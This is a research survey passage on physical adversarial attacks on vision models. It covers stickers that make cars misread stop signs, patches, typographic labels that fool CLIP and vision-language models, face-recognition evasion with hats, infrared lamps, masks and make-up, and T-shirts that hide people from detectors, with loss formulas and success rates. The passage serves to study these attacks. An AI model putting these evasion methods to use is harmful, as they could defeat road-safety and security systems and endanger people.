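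Eykholt and colleagues thought simulation alone would miss physical effects, so they averaged over real photographs of signs, with some simulated changes added. Athalye and colleagues objected that taking and preparing many photographs of every object takes a lot of work, and that the approach doesn't extend to solid objects. These objections matter little for a flat sign that anyone can photograph.

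The stickers are easy to see, but the researchers shaped them like graffiti or abstract art so that a passer-by would take them for ordinary vandalism. This relaxes Kurakin's constraint that nobody should notice a change.

The researchers tested two networks they had trained themselves, one on American signs and one on German signs with American stop signs added. The goal was to make the networks classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a phone from a car travelling at up to 20 miles an hour, from about 250 feet away until the car had passed it, and classified every tenth frame.

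| Network | Change to the stop sign | Stationary images classified as the target | Drive-by frames classified as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | Poster over the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| American signs | Stickers like graffiti | 66.67% | – |
| American signs | Black and white rectangles | 100% | 84.8% |
| German signs | Black and white rectangles | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these successes were narrow. From five feet away at a 45-degree angle, the first network gave the sign with the rectangles a probability of 0.37 for the speed limit and 0.31 for a stop sign. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted neither answer, which would still be dangerous at a junction but is not the result the attacker wanted.

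A larger problem is that the researchers cropped every image to the sign by hand before classifying it, which no one would do in a car. When they cropped the images semi-randomly instead, the rate of target answers fell to about 70% on the first network and 60% on the second.

### A patch for any scene

The turtle and the stop sign each needed their own pattern. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a sticker that works beside any object, by extending the average to the scene itself:

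maximise the average of ln p_t over images x, places l and transformations g

In this formula, p_t is the probability of the target class after the program has turned and scaled the patch according to g and pasted it onto image x at place l. Because the patch has to work on many unrelated pictures, it cannot rely on any one background. The researchers put a patch targeting the class "toaster" on a table next to a banana. VGG16, another standard image network, classified the scene as a banana with 97% confidence before they added the patch and as a toaster with 99% confidence afterwards.

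Brown and colleagues attributed this to how classifiers learn. A photograph may show several things, but training gives it a single label, so the network has to pick out the most prominent item. The patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. A toaster photograph of the same size fooled the network much less often.

The attack requires much less knowledge than the earlier ones. The attacker need not know the scene, the camera angle or the lighting, and someone with no expertise could download the design and print it. To test whether the attacker needs access to the target network, the researchers trained a single patch on four networks together and pasted it onto pictures for a fifth. The patch fooled the fifth network too, but it had to be larger than one made for a known network. It fooled a phone app it was not designed for only when it filled a significant part of the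 picture.

They also dropped the requirement that the attack go unnoticed. Like Serban and colleagues, they argued that many systems run with no person watching, and they added that anyone who does see the patch may take it for art. Defences that only resist faint changes to every pixel would not stop this kind of attacker. Later researchers put patches on T-shirts that hide a person from recognition systems and on stickers for hats, and people wearing these do have to consider onlookers.

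### The dispute over detectors

All these attacks were on classifiers, but a car needs a detector, which has to find the sign first. In July 2017, the month the stop-sign stickers first appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that drivers had little to fear. They reasoned that a pattern that works at one distance fails at others, so a car could take a majority vote over many frames and still stop.

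Researchers altered pictures of stop signs with standard attacks, printed them on A4 paper and tested them on YOLO, a fast object detector. From half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered with the most effective attack. From 1.5 metres, the figures were 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. The researchers also attached larger prints to a real stop sign, which was still bigger than the prints, and drove towards it several times. YOLO rarely got an altered sign wrong. In one run, it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest.

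The evidence was weaker than the paper's title suggested. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs too, so the attack had few detections to prevent. One set of patterns, computed against a separate sign classifier, worked better from farther away. YOLO detected 47% of those signs at half a metre and only 7% at 1.5 metres. Cameras capture coarse patterns better than fine ones at a distance. None of the methods averaged over distances when computing a pattern, so the experiment could not show that a pattern designed for many distances would fail.

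*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested YOLO and a slower detector, Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos of the stickered stop signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues attributed the stickers' success against classifiers to cropping. Cutting closely around a sign and resizing the result removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are never that exact, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box, and the detector also processes the surroundings. The paper claimed only that nobody had shown that detectors could be fooled, not that they were immune.

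Within two months, three of the same four researchers contradicted their earlier conclusion. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although the changes had to be large.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, then adapted their stickers. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. For what they called a disappearance attack, a hiding attack on a sign, they minimised

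max P(s, b, stop sign) over all cells s and boxes b

The program lowered the highest stop-sign probability among all the boxes, because once that falls below the detection threshold, the others are below it too. At each step it also moved and rotated the sign at random within the scene, because early patterns had failed as soon as the sign changed position. The researchers then filmed the printed versions from 30 feet away until the sign left the picture. They had computed the patterns for YOLO v2 and ran the same design on Faster R-CNN to test whether it worked on another detector.

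| Frames in which the detector missed the stop sign | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, white-box | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, by transfer | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Eykholt and colleagues also pursued the opposite goal with a creation attack, in which stickers on a wall or cupboard make the detector detect stop signs that do not exist. The program that designs the stickers first raises the detector's confidence that a box contains an object, then the probability that the object is a stop sign. With the camera within 10 feet, YOLO v2 detected the false signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

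*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) tested more directly whether altered stop signs could fool a detector, Faster R-CNN, at different distances. The attack applied expectation over transformation to every region the detector proposed, and changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the word. For each of three altered signs, the researchers stood a real stop sign beside it in a car park and filmed while driving towards both from about 200 feet, at 5 to 15 miles an hour. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame of all three videos. It detected the sign designed to look like a person as a stop sign in one frame of 405, as a person in 190 and as nothing in 214. It never detected the other two altered signs as stop signs in their videos of 445 and 367 frames.

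The real sign serves as a control, ruling out distance and poor light as reasons for the misses. A majority vote would not have corrected this detector's errors. But the attacker had white-box access, and two of the three designs transferred poorly to other detectors. For the sign with no target class, six of the seven others found a stop sign in all 15 test photographs, and the seventh found one in 12 of them. The signs also looked obviously odd. By mid-2018 it was clear that a pattern could fool a known detector at many distances, but nobody had shown that it could fool the unknown detector in a car on sale.

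### Tests on cars that people can buy

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed speed-limit signs that consistently misled the commercial recognition system of a real car in road conditions. The attack was black-box, and the researchers called it the first of its kind to succeed. Results from one car are little evidence about others.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which made five combinations of car and sign. The researchers rebuilt three published hiding attacks, including the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, and computed each on two public detectors. This gave 30 tests, each run three times on the roof of a car park.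 The study assumed an attacker who has no access to the car's software and sends it no queries.

Every run failed in 28 of the 30 tests, and every run succeeded in the other two, which both used a stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, with a published rate of 18.9%, accounted for one of the two successes, while an attack with a published rate of 89.8% failed on every car.

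Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds while it was stationary, took the sign away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. These cars store a detected sign and its position until they have passed it, however long that takes.

Such a memory changes what the attacker needs. Divide the approach to a sign into m stretches, each long enough for the car to store what it detects, and suppose that the attack works in each stretch with probability p. To hide a sign, it must work in all of them. To create a false sign, it needs to work only once:

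hiding: pᵐ  creating: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, an attempt to hide a sign succeeds 3% of the time and an attempt to create one 97% of the time. Counting frames would give 50% for both. Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of hiding attacks on known detectors in this way. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues had worked in 56.8% of frames on average, but their recalculated success rate was 6.6%. The stickers had hidden the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Lu and colleagues had relied on a majority vote to protect the car, but a car that remembers the signs it detects needs to detect a sign in only one frame.

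The results in different stretches are probably related, so the true gap between hiding and creating is likely to be smaller than the formula gives. The test cars also drove at only 5 miles an hour, so they had about six times as long to detect each sign as they would have had at 30. This made hiding harder than it would be on a road.

Memory also cannot fully explain why attacks failed. The car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. The more basic obstacle seems to be transferring an attack to an unknown detector. For an attacker who can do that, making a car detect a false sign is a more promising goal than hiding a real one, but the tests on the four cars covered only hiding.

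### Labels written by hand

An attacker needs only a pen and paper to fool some classifiers. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes such an attack on CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures paired with captions. CLIP turns a picture and a list of possible descriptions into embeddings and chooses the description whose embedding is closest to the picture's. It classified a Granny Smith apple correctly with 85.6% confidence. When a handwritten label reading "iPod" was stuck on the apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. Parts of the network respond both to a thing and to its written name, so a word in the picture counts as evidence that the thing is there.

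Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. As with the turtle, the attacker chooses a specific wrong answer, in this case by writing it down. The attacker computes no gradient, sends no queries and trains no substitute, so keeping the model secret or limiting queries offers no protection. Anyone nearby can read the label, although a word on a piece of paper looks less suspicious than a swirling patch. The attack also depends on the model having learned to connect words with pictures. Most classifiers trained on a fixed list of classes have little reason to learn this.

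The weakness persists in newer vision-language models, which combine an image network with a large language model to answer questions about pictures. *SCAM* (Westerhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on 1,162 photographs of objects with misleading handwritten words. The words still caused errors, and the number of errors depended largely on the image network used in the model. Models with larger language components were misled less. Words added to the photographs by computer had much the same effect as handwritten ones, so an attacker could test a label on screen before writing it.

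## Hats, masks and make-up against newer face recognition, 2018 to 2026

Most newer face recognition systems compare embeddings and treat a face as unknown if it isn't close enough to any stored reference. An attacker trying to dodge recognition can therefore succeed by matching nobody, and no longer has to make another person's name score highest, as with the networks that Sharif and colleagues attacked with printed glasses.

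### Similarity and a threshold

Many of these systems measure resemblance by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The value is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Let f(x + r) be the embedding of the altered face, e_own the wearer's stored reference, e_t the target's reference and τ the threshold. The two goals are then:

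dodging: cos(f(x + r), e_own) < τ
impersonation: cos(f(x + r), e_t) ≥ τ

Suppose the threshold is 0.40, and Anna's bare face has a similarity of 0.70 to her own reference and 0.10 to Clara's. A pattern that lowers the 0.70 to 0.35 lets her dodge recognition, as long as she matches nobody else on the list. To pass as Clara, she has to raise the 0.10 to at least 0.40. This is harder, even though both similarities have to move by about 0.30. Almost anything that covers or distorts a face lowers its similarity to the original, but few changes make it resemble one particular stranger.

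Impersonation also depends on how the system uses the similarity score. If a pattern gives Anna a similarity of 0.45 to herself and 0.42 to Clara, she passes at a gate where she claims to be Clara, because the gate compares her only with Clara's reference. A system that searches all its references would still rank Anna first.

Some systems use distance instead of similarity, which reverses the inequalities. FaceNet, a network Google published in 2015, produces embeddings of length 1, so the squared distance between two embeddings a and b equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b). A common FaceNet squared-distance threshold of 1.242 therefore corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.38.

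### A sticker on a hat

Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, used white-box access to dodge ArcFace, one of the best public face recognition models at the time. They printed a rectangular colour sticker for each wearer to put on the front of a hat. A rectangle is easier to cut out than spectacle frames, but it bends around the hat and tilts with it. Their program bent a simulated sticker into a parabola, tilted it, drew it onto a photograph of the wearer and shrank the result to the 112 × 112 pixels that ArcFace takes. It then adjusted the colours to minimise

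cos(f(x + r), e_own) + 0.0001 · TV(r)

averaged over small random changes in the bend, the tilt and the position. TV is the total variation penalty from the work on glasses. Komkov and Petiushko dropped the non-printability score because it made no difference in their experiments. The sticker worked best as low on the forehead as possible, so the wearers pulled their hats down to their eyes. The finished patterns looked rather like raised eyebrows.

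Ten people aged 5 to 36 each wore their sticker for one full-face photograph in even light. The researchers compared it with a photograph of the same person in the same hat without the sticker, so the hat does not explain the result. Similarity to the wearer's reference fell by more than 0.5 for most people, and for nine of the ten it fell to 0.2 or lower. The two smallest drops were for children under ten, whom ArcFace recognised less well to begin with.

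Komkov and Petiushko gave no success rate, because it would depend on the similarity threshold for a match. ArcFace's threshold ranges from 0.328 to 0.823 in one standard test, depending on how many false matches the operator accepts. Nine of the ten wearers would have gone unrecognised even at the lowest threshold. Four of the wearers also posed with their heads tilted or turned and under different lights. The stickers still worked, though less well when the wearer leaned back and less of the hat was visible. They also lowered similarity scores on other models, but by less.

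### Infrared lights in a cap

A sticker on the forehead is easy to notice, so *Invisible Mask* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018) instead used small infrared lamps mounted under the peak of a cap and pointed at the wearer's face. People cannot see this light, but cameras whose lenses do not block infrared record it as pale purple spots. The attacker has white-box access to FaceNet and, for impersonation, at least one photograph of the target.

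Only one experimenter wore the cap. In the dodging test, he turned his head as far as he could in front of a camera for five seconds. The software found no face in any frame, so FaceNet received no face to compare. This is a hiding attack on the step that locates the eyes and mouth, though Zhou and colleagues call it dodging.

For impersonation, their program adds up to five spots of light to the attacker's photograph and adjusts the position, size and brightness of each to bring the embedding closer to the target's. The experimenter then moved real lamps to match, using a tool that showed the remaining distance as he worked. He had ten minutes for each of four targets and got below the threshold for all of them with three lamps. The researchers had chosen targets whose embeddings were already between 1.242 and 1.4 from his, a cosine similarity of 0.30 to 0.38, so the lamps had to raise similarity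 by less than 0.08.

A larger test on image files shows how much this choice mattered. For three attackers, the program found a working pattern of spots for 73% to 76% of targets in that closest group. The success rate was 47% to 48% for targets between 1.4 and 1.55 away, and 14% to 19% for those between 1.55 and 1.7. The paper's headline figure of over 70% applies only when the network already rates the attacker and target as similar. An intruder who can pick any of several hundred employees may well find such a target. In the example above, Clara would be 1.8 away from Anna, farther than any target in the test.

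Zhou and colleagues kept the physical tests small for medical reasons. They estimated that the lamps lit the skin about 50% more strongly than sunlight, and the experimenter rested for five minutes after each minute of exposure.

### One mask for thirty people

The hat stickers and the light patterns were each designed for one wearer. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) designed a single pattern meant to let anyone evade recognition by wearing it on a cloth face mask, which the COVID-19 pandemic had made common. They had white-box access to an ArcFace model. Their program used a three-dimensional reconstruction of each face to draw the mask onto 500 photographs of 100 people, and adjusted the pattern to lower the average similarity between each masked face and that person's own reference. In digital tests on people outside this group, the mask reduced average similarity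 from about 0.7 to about 0.1. A mask made for one person lowered it by only about 0.1 more.

For the physical test, 15 men and 15 women walked down a long corridor towards a surveillance camera, seven times each. The researchers set the threshold at 0.38, which accepted 1% of false matches. They also made masked faces easier to recognise by adding pictures with a digitally drawn mask to each person's reference.

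| What the participant wore | Share of frames with a detected face in which the system recognised the participant |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.83% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.76% |
| Blue disposable mask | 53.04% |
| Mask showing the lower half of a man's face | 30.85% |
| Mask showing the lower half of a woman's face | 28.36% |
| Adversarial mask, fabric | 5.72% |
| Adversarial mask, paper | 4.61% |

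The system identified a person only if it recognised them in at least seven out of ten frames in a row. Under this rule, the fabric mask concealed 29 of the 30 participants, while none of the ordinary masks concealed more than five. The masks printed with a man's or woman's face prevented recognition in about 70% of frames, but the system still identified at least 25 of the 30 wearers because it needed only one run of ten frames that met the threshold.

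This is stronger evidence than a handful of posed photographs, but the camera was running the same model the researchers had designed the mask for. The effect was similar when they ran faces from the same videos through other models, but those models had much in common with the first, including the same family of network architectures.

It is less clear whether the mask would escape notice. Zolfi and colleagues argue that it blends in because its pattern continues the contours of the face. But the pattern resembles the lower half of a man's face, even when the program trained only on pictures of women, so a woman wearing it might attract some attention. Digitally covering the pattern also weakened the attack. When the researchers painted a plain blue mask over it in the video frames, recognition rose from 5.72% of frames to 57.3%.

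### Make-up from a generator and from an artist

In *Adv-Makeup*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021) chose impersonation, which they considered much harder than dodging, and assumed black-box access. A generator paints eye shadow around the attacker's eyes, and a second network scores how much it looks like real make-up, as in the later work on glasses. Further penalties smooth the edge where the make-up meets the skin. To raise similarity to the target t, the attack minimises 1 − cos(f(x + r), e_t) on several known models.

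A pattern tuned to a few models may exploit quirks that no other model shares. Yin and colleagues therefore set one of the known models aside in each round of training. The program computes an update that helps against the others, checks whether it also helps against the one left out, and combines the two results. The target is another model that the program never uses. The resulting make-up worked better against each of four target models than glasses, hat stickers and several other attacks did, in tests on 1,000 pairs of faces from each of two collections.

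These tests used image files and lenient thresholds, between 0.167 and 0.409 depending on the model. At those settings, each model accepts one stranger in a hundred even without make-up, whereas accuracy tests commonly allow one false match in a million. Yin and colleagues also ran a small physical trial against two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's. According to *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021), the make-up in that trial was a tattoo patch stuck around one person's eyes, which people nearby could easily notice.

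Guetta and colleagues used real cosmetics to dodge recognition. Their attacker has no access to the target, an ArcFace model, and prepares with FaceNet instead. Software marks the region of the face that most affects FaceNet's output, and a person uses a photo-editing tool to add make-up there, in everyday colours only. These two steps are repeated until FaceNet no longer recognises the attacker in the picture. A make-up artist then copies the result onto the attacker's skin.

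Twenty people walked past two corridor cameras. The system recognised them in 47.57% of frames without make-up, 33.73% with random make-up and 1.22% with the calculated make-up. It already missed them in about half the frames without make-up, which made the task easier. Even so, the drop from 33.73% to 1.22% is large for a pattern that an artist copied by hand from a picture designed for a different network. Exact colours and edges apparently matter less for dodging than the work on glasses had suggested.

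### Which kind of knowledge matters

These experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing them does not show whether the accessory, the goal or the attacker's access explains their different results. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, varied four factors separately: the type of change, the attacker's knowledge, the goal, and whether each face gets its own pattern or several share one. They drew the accessories onto image files and did not test them on people.

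They tested dodging on five networks that choose among 100 enrolled people. The attacker knew nothing about the network, only its training data, only its architecture, or both. In the first three cases the attacker designed the pattern on a substitute and relied on transfer. Averaged over the five networks, the shares of images that the network misidentified were:

| Accessory | Nothing known | Training data known | Architecture known | Both known |
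|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers on cheeks and forehead | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Face mask with a grid of colours | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |

Knowing the architecture helped attackers far more than knowing the training data. Sticker attacks on FaceNet succeeded 1% of the time when the attacker knew the training data and 92% of the time when the attacker knew the architecture. The set-up probably exaggerates this gap, because Tong and colleagues built each network by adding a new last layer to a published one. A substitute with the same architecture would have started from the same parameters as the target, so the attacker may have known a good deal more than the architecture. The practical lesson is much the same, since developers often build on published networks.

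The type of accessory mattered most when many people shared a pattern. With one pattern for 20 faces, masks still succeeded on 71% of images on average, glasses on 20% and stickers on 14%. The cloth mask's success in the corridor fits this result.

Tong and colleagues also attacked systems that compare the similarity between face embeddings with a threshold, and these were easier to dodge without any knowledge of the system. Glasses succeeded on 79% of images against one such system, VGGFace, compared with 23% against the version that chose among 100 names. This may be partly because a dodger's similarity score only has to fall below the threshold. The success rate also includes any failures to recognise a face that would have happened without the glasses.

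### Cameras that work in the dark

Microsoft's Windows Hello login system and some other access controls photograph faces in near-infrared light, which works in a dark room. These images have one channel instead of three and vary less with the lighting, so an attacker might have less to manipulate. Cohen and Sharif tested this in *Accessorize in the Dark* (2023), using printed glasses like those in Sharif's earlier experiments.

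The systems they attacked compare a near-infrared picture with a gallery of ordinary photographs and choose the most similar person, without a threshold. For impersonation it is therefore not enough to move towards the target. The program also has to push down every rival who comes close, which Cohen and Sharif did with the penalty

average over all people c of max(0, cos(f(x + r), e_c) − cos(f(x + r), e_t) + 0.2)

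The penalty for a person is zero when the target's score is at least 0.2 higher than that person's. Adding this penalty and a term that lowers similarity to the wearer raised the success rate on image files from 84% to 91%.

The glasses had to be grey, and the printer could produce only shades that the near-infrared camera recorded as 40 to 180 on a scale from 0 to 255. Three people wore them in a dark room for white-box attacks on six models. Dodging succeeded in 98.33% of photographs and impersonation in 77.77%. Impersonation results varied by wearer and target. Most pairings succeeded in all ten of their photographs, but two never did. One of the six models had extra training against patches, which reduced impersonation to 36.66% but left dodging at 96.66%.

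The attack worked less reliably on models it wasn't designed for. Glasses designed for one model let the wearer dodge closely related models in 23% to 63% of photographs. When glasses were transferred between those models and one with a different design, the dodging rate was usually below 15%, and no impersonation succeeded. Near-infrared cameras therefore offer little protection against an attacker who has a copy of the model, but one who guesses the wrong kind of network would probably fail. Cohen and Sharif also added face masks to images digitally and found that the patterns added odd facial features, which casts some doubt on how inconspicuous the cloth mask was.

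### A patch built from scores

The attacks on ArcFace and FaceNet so far needed gradients from some network, even if it was only a substitute. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, used only similarity scores. Their method, GaP, builds a grey patch for the forehead out of soft-edged blobs:

1. Start with a blank patch.
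2. Generate a batch of random blobs and mirror each one, so that the patch stays symmetrical.
3. Add each blob to the patch in turn and ask the model how similar the face still is to another photograph of the same person.
4. Keep the blob that lowers similarity most, and repeat. Start again from a blank patch from time to time, and remember the best patch so far.

The search takes between 10,000 and 20,000 queries (the paper gives both figures). Microsoft's cloud service allows ten requests a second by default on its paid plans, so 10,000 queries would take about 17 minutes. On the free plan, which allows 20 requests a minute, they would take more than eight hours.

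In tests on image files, the patch dodged ArcFace, the model that had supplied the scores, for 80.7% of pairs of photographs, and FaceNet for 86.4%. In a control test, a patch cut from another person's forehead, made without any search, dodged FaceNet for 68.2% of pairs but ArcFace for only 5.7%. Most of the apparent transfer to FaceNet may therefore come from covering part of the face with something skin-like. The lower edge of the patch, just above the eyebrows, accounted for nearly all of the effect, which agrees with the low position of the hat stickers.

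Ten people then wore the printed patch on video while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The paper reports separate results for indoor light and outdoor daylight, although its limitations section describes the tests as indoor only. It gives no misidentification rates for the same people without the patch, so it is unclear how much of the error the patch caused. Kaznacheev and colleagues did not test commercial systems.

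### Transfer to commercial systems

In their July 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues describe transfer to unknown commercial systems without queries as a central challenge for patches and stickers on the face. One cause is that a pattern can fit the substitute models too closely. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition* found that transfer depends on the pattern from which the search starts and gets worse when the changes are large, although Papernot and colleagues had found that larger changes improved transfer for handwritten digits. A wearer who doesn't know the system therefore cannot count on larger changes to fool it.

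Wei and colleagues describe a remedy that restricts patches to patterns resembling natural facial features, because different networks are more likely to respond similarly to them. The eyebrows on the hat stickers and the false chin on the cloth mask appeared without this restriction.

Many commercial products run liveness checks. According to Wei and colleagues, these checks can detect flat accessories, which are also less effective against commercial systems in general. The strongest physical results in the survey come from AT3D, a method that computes the shape and colours of a 3D-printed piece that the attacker fixes to the face. In physical tests it got past four commercial services that check for fake faces, as well as two mobile systems and two access control systems. The printed piece would look much more suspicious to staff than a hat or a pair of glasses, so it suits an unattended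 door.

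## T-shirts and other clothes that hide a person from detectors, 2019 to 2026

A printed hat or mask may stop a system from recognising a face, but the system can still detect that somebody is there. Since 2019, researchers have also designed clothes to hide the wearer from person detectors. If the detector misses the wearer, software that relies on it can't count them, follow them or raise an alarm about them, although a guard watching the video would still see them.

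### Every box has to fail

YOLOv2, the target in most of the early experiments, predicts 845 boxes for a 416 × 416 pixel image, and many of them may overlap the same person. To report each person only once, the software applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and discards others that overlap it heavily.

This step makes hiding harder, as Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*. If a pattern suppresses only the best box, the software keeps the second best and still reports the person. To hide from a detector, an attacker therefore has to push the score of every box on the body below the cut-off at the same time, whereas an attacker can fool a classifier by making one wrong class score higher than the right one.

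Eykholt and colleagues had minimised only the highest score when they hid stop signs. Wu and colleagues instead minimised a sum over all the boxes:

Σ max(sᵢ + 1, 0)²

Here sᵢ is the raw score of box i, and a positive score counts as a detection. Boxes with scores of 2, 0.5 and −3 contribute 9, 2.25 and 0. The program therefore puts the most weight on lowering the first score, less on the second and none on the third, which is already far below the cut-off. If it minimised only the highest score, it would not lower the second until the first had fallen to the same level.

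People are also harder to hide than road signs because they differ in size, pose and clothing, and a shirt leaves the face, hands and legs uncovered. Stop signs all look alike, and an attacker can cover the whole surface.

### The cardboard patch

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, hid people from YOLOv2 with a printed patch about 40 cm square, which a person holds in front of their body. The attacker has white-box access and minimises a loss with three parts:

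α · NPS + β · TV + L_obj

NPS and TV are the printability and smoothness penalties from the work on glasses, and NPS is used in its later, nearest-colour form. L_obj is the highest objectness score in the picture. Objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely a box is to contain an object of any kind.

The program runs YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians from INRIA, a standard collection. It pastes the current patch onto the middle of each person it finds, with random changes in size, brightness, contrast and noise and a rotation of up to 20 degrees. It then runs YOLOv2 again and adjusts the patch to lower the loss. Because the detector locates the people, the attacker doesn't need labelled pictures and could even use footage from the camera they want to evade.

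YOLOv2 also gives each box a score for every class, such as person or dog. Thys and colleagues tried lowering the person score, the objectness score, or the product of the two, and measured how many people the detector still found at a cut-off of 0.4.

| Patch pasted onto the person | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Designed to lower the person score | 77.58% |
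| Designed to lower the product | 39.31% |
| Designed to lower objectness | 26.46% |

The first figure is 100% by definition, because the researchers treated YOLOv2's detections of people in the unaltered pictures as correct. Patches that targeted the person score tended to make the detector report something other than a person. One patch that targeted the product came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 detected it as one. Being detected as another object wouldn't help an intruder if the system raised an alarm for any moving object.

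All these percentages come from patches pasted into image files. The researchers also filmed people holding a printed patch and reported that it worked quite well, but gave no success rate. The patch had to be held in the right place because the program had only pasted it onto the centre of a person. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

Thys and colleagues suggested that a T-shirt could carry a similar print. Less than a week after their paper appeared, a website was selling shirts with the patch, Peng (2019) reported for the technology outlet Synced. David Ha, a researcher at Google, pointed out that such a shirt could work only against systems that used a variant of YOLOv2. The patch was also less suited to shirts because it was designed for flat cardboard, and cloth folds when the wearer moves.

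### Modelling the folds in a shirt

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, built the folding into the calculation. Expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, had covered rotation, scaling and changes of light, all of which treat the object as rigid. To these the researchers added a thin plate spline, a formula that describes how a flat sheet bends smoothly when some of its points move. It gives the displacement of a pixel at position (φ, ψ) as

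Δ = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ), where U(r) = r² log r

and rᵢ is the distance from the pixel to control point i. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole sheet. The sum adds local bends around the control points. One such formula gives the horizontal displacement and another the vertical.

To find out how real shirts bend, the researchers printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. The points where the squares meet served as control points, up to 8 × 16 of them in each frame. The researchers then compared pairs of frames:

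1. They marked four corners of the cloth by hand, and the software used these to correct for the change of perspective between the frames.
2. The software matched each control point in one frame with the nearest one in the other.
3. It solved a set of linear equations for the values of a and c that moved each point to its match.

Each solution records one real deformation, which the program can apply to any pattern. If a crease pulls one control point three pixels to the left while its neighbours stay still, the pattern between them moves by intermediate amounts.

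The program then searched for the pattern that minimised the sum of two terms. The first was the highest person score among the boxes overlapping the wearer, averaged over the training frames and random transformations. The second was λ times the total variation. Xu and colleagues also printed 960 coloured cells on a shirt, photographed them and fitted a formula that predicts how each colour will look on the cloth. They used this formula instead of a printability penalty. They trained on 1,469 frames from 30 videos and kept another ten videos for digital tests.

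### What the T-shirt achieved

For the physical test, people wore the printed shirts in 24 new videos, next to others in ordinary clothes. The researchers used a cut-off of 0.7, at which both detectors found more than 97% of people in ordinary clothes. They compared their shirt with one designed without the spline and one designed by Thys and colleagues' method. The results are percentages of video frames in which the detector missed the wearer.

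| Shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, physical | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Without the spline | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| With the spline | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The 2019 preprint of the same paper reported success rates against YOLOv2 of 79% in digital tests and 63% in physical tests, and 27% for the earlier patch. Articles that quote those numbers probably rely on the preprint.

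Modelling the folds raised the success rate against YOLOv2 by 20 percentage points in the physical test. The detector still found the wearer in 43% of frames, and software that tracks people from one frame to the next could fill in many of the missed frames. The success rate was 64% indoors and 47% outdoors, where the light varied more. It was 59% in places and on people that were not in the training videos.

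The shirt worked better in some postures than in others. In separate tests, with the camera one or two metres away and pointing straight at the wearer, the success rate was 63% for running on the spot, 53% for crouching and 32% for sitting. Covering the print with a hand could also make the attack fail. The shirt worked well at angles of up to about 20 degrees and distances of up to about four metres. Success fell sharply at 30 degrees, because part of the pattern was hidden, and beyond seven metres the camera could no longer capture the print clearly.

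The smoothness setting λ shows why a good result on screen can be a poor guide to what to print. Xu and colleagues tested three values:

| λ | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, physical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 74% | 57% |
| 5 | 69% | 55% |

With the lowest setting, the program could use fine, sharp detail. The resulting pattern did best in digital tests but worst in physical ones, because a camera blurs such detail. With the highest setting, the pattern lost less when printed but was weaker to begin with. An attacker who chose a design by its digital score would therefore have printed the least effective of the three.

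### One shirt for two detectors

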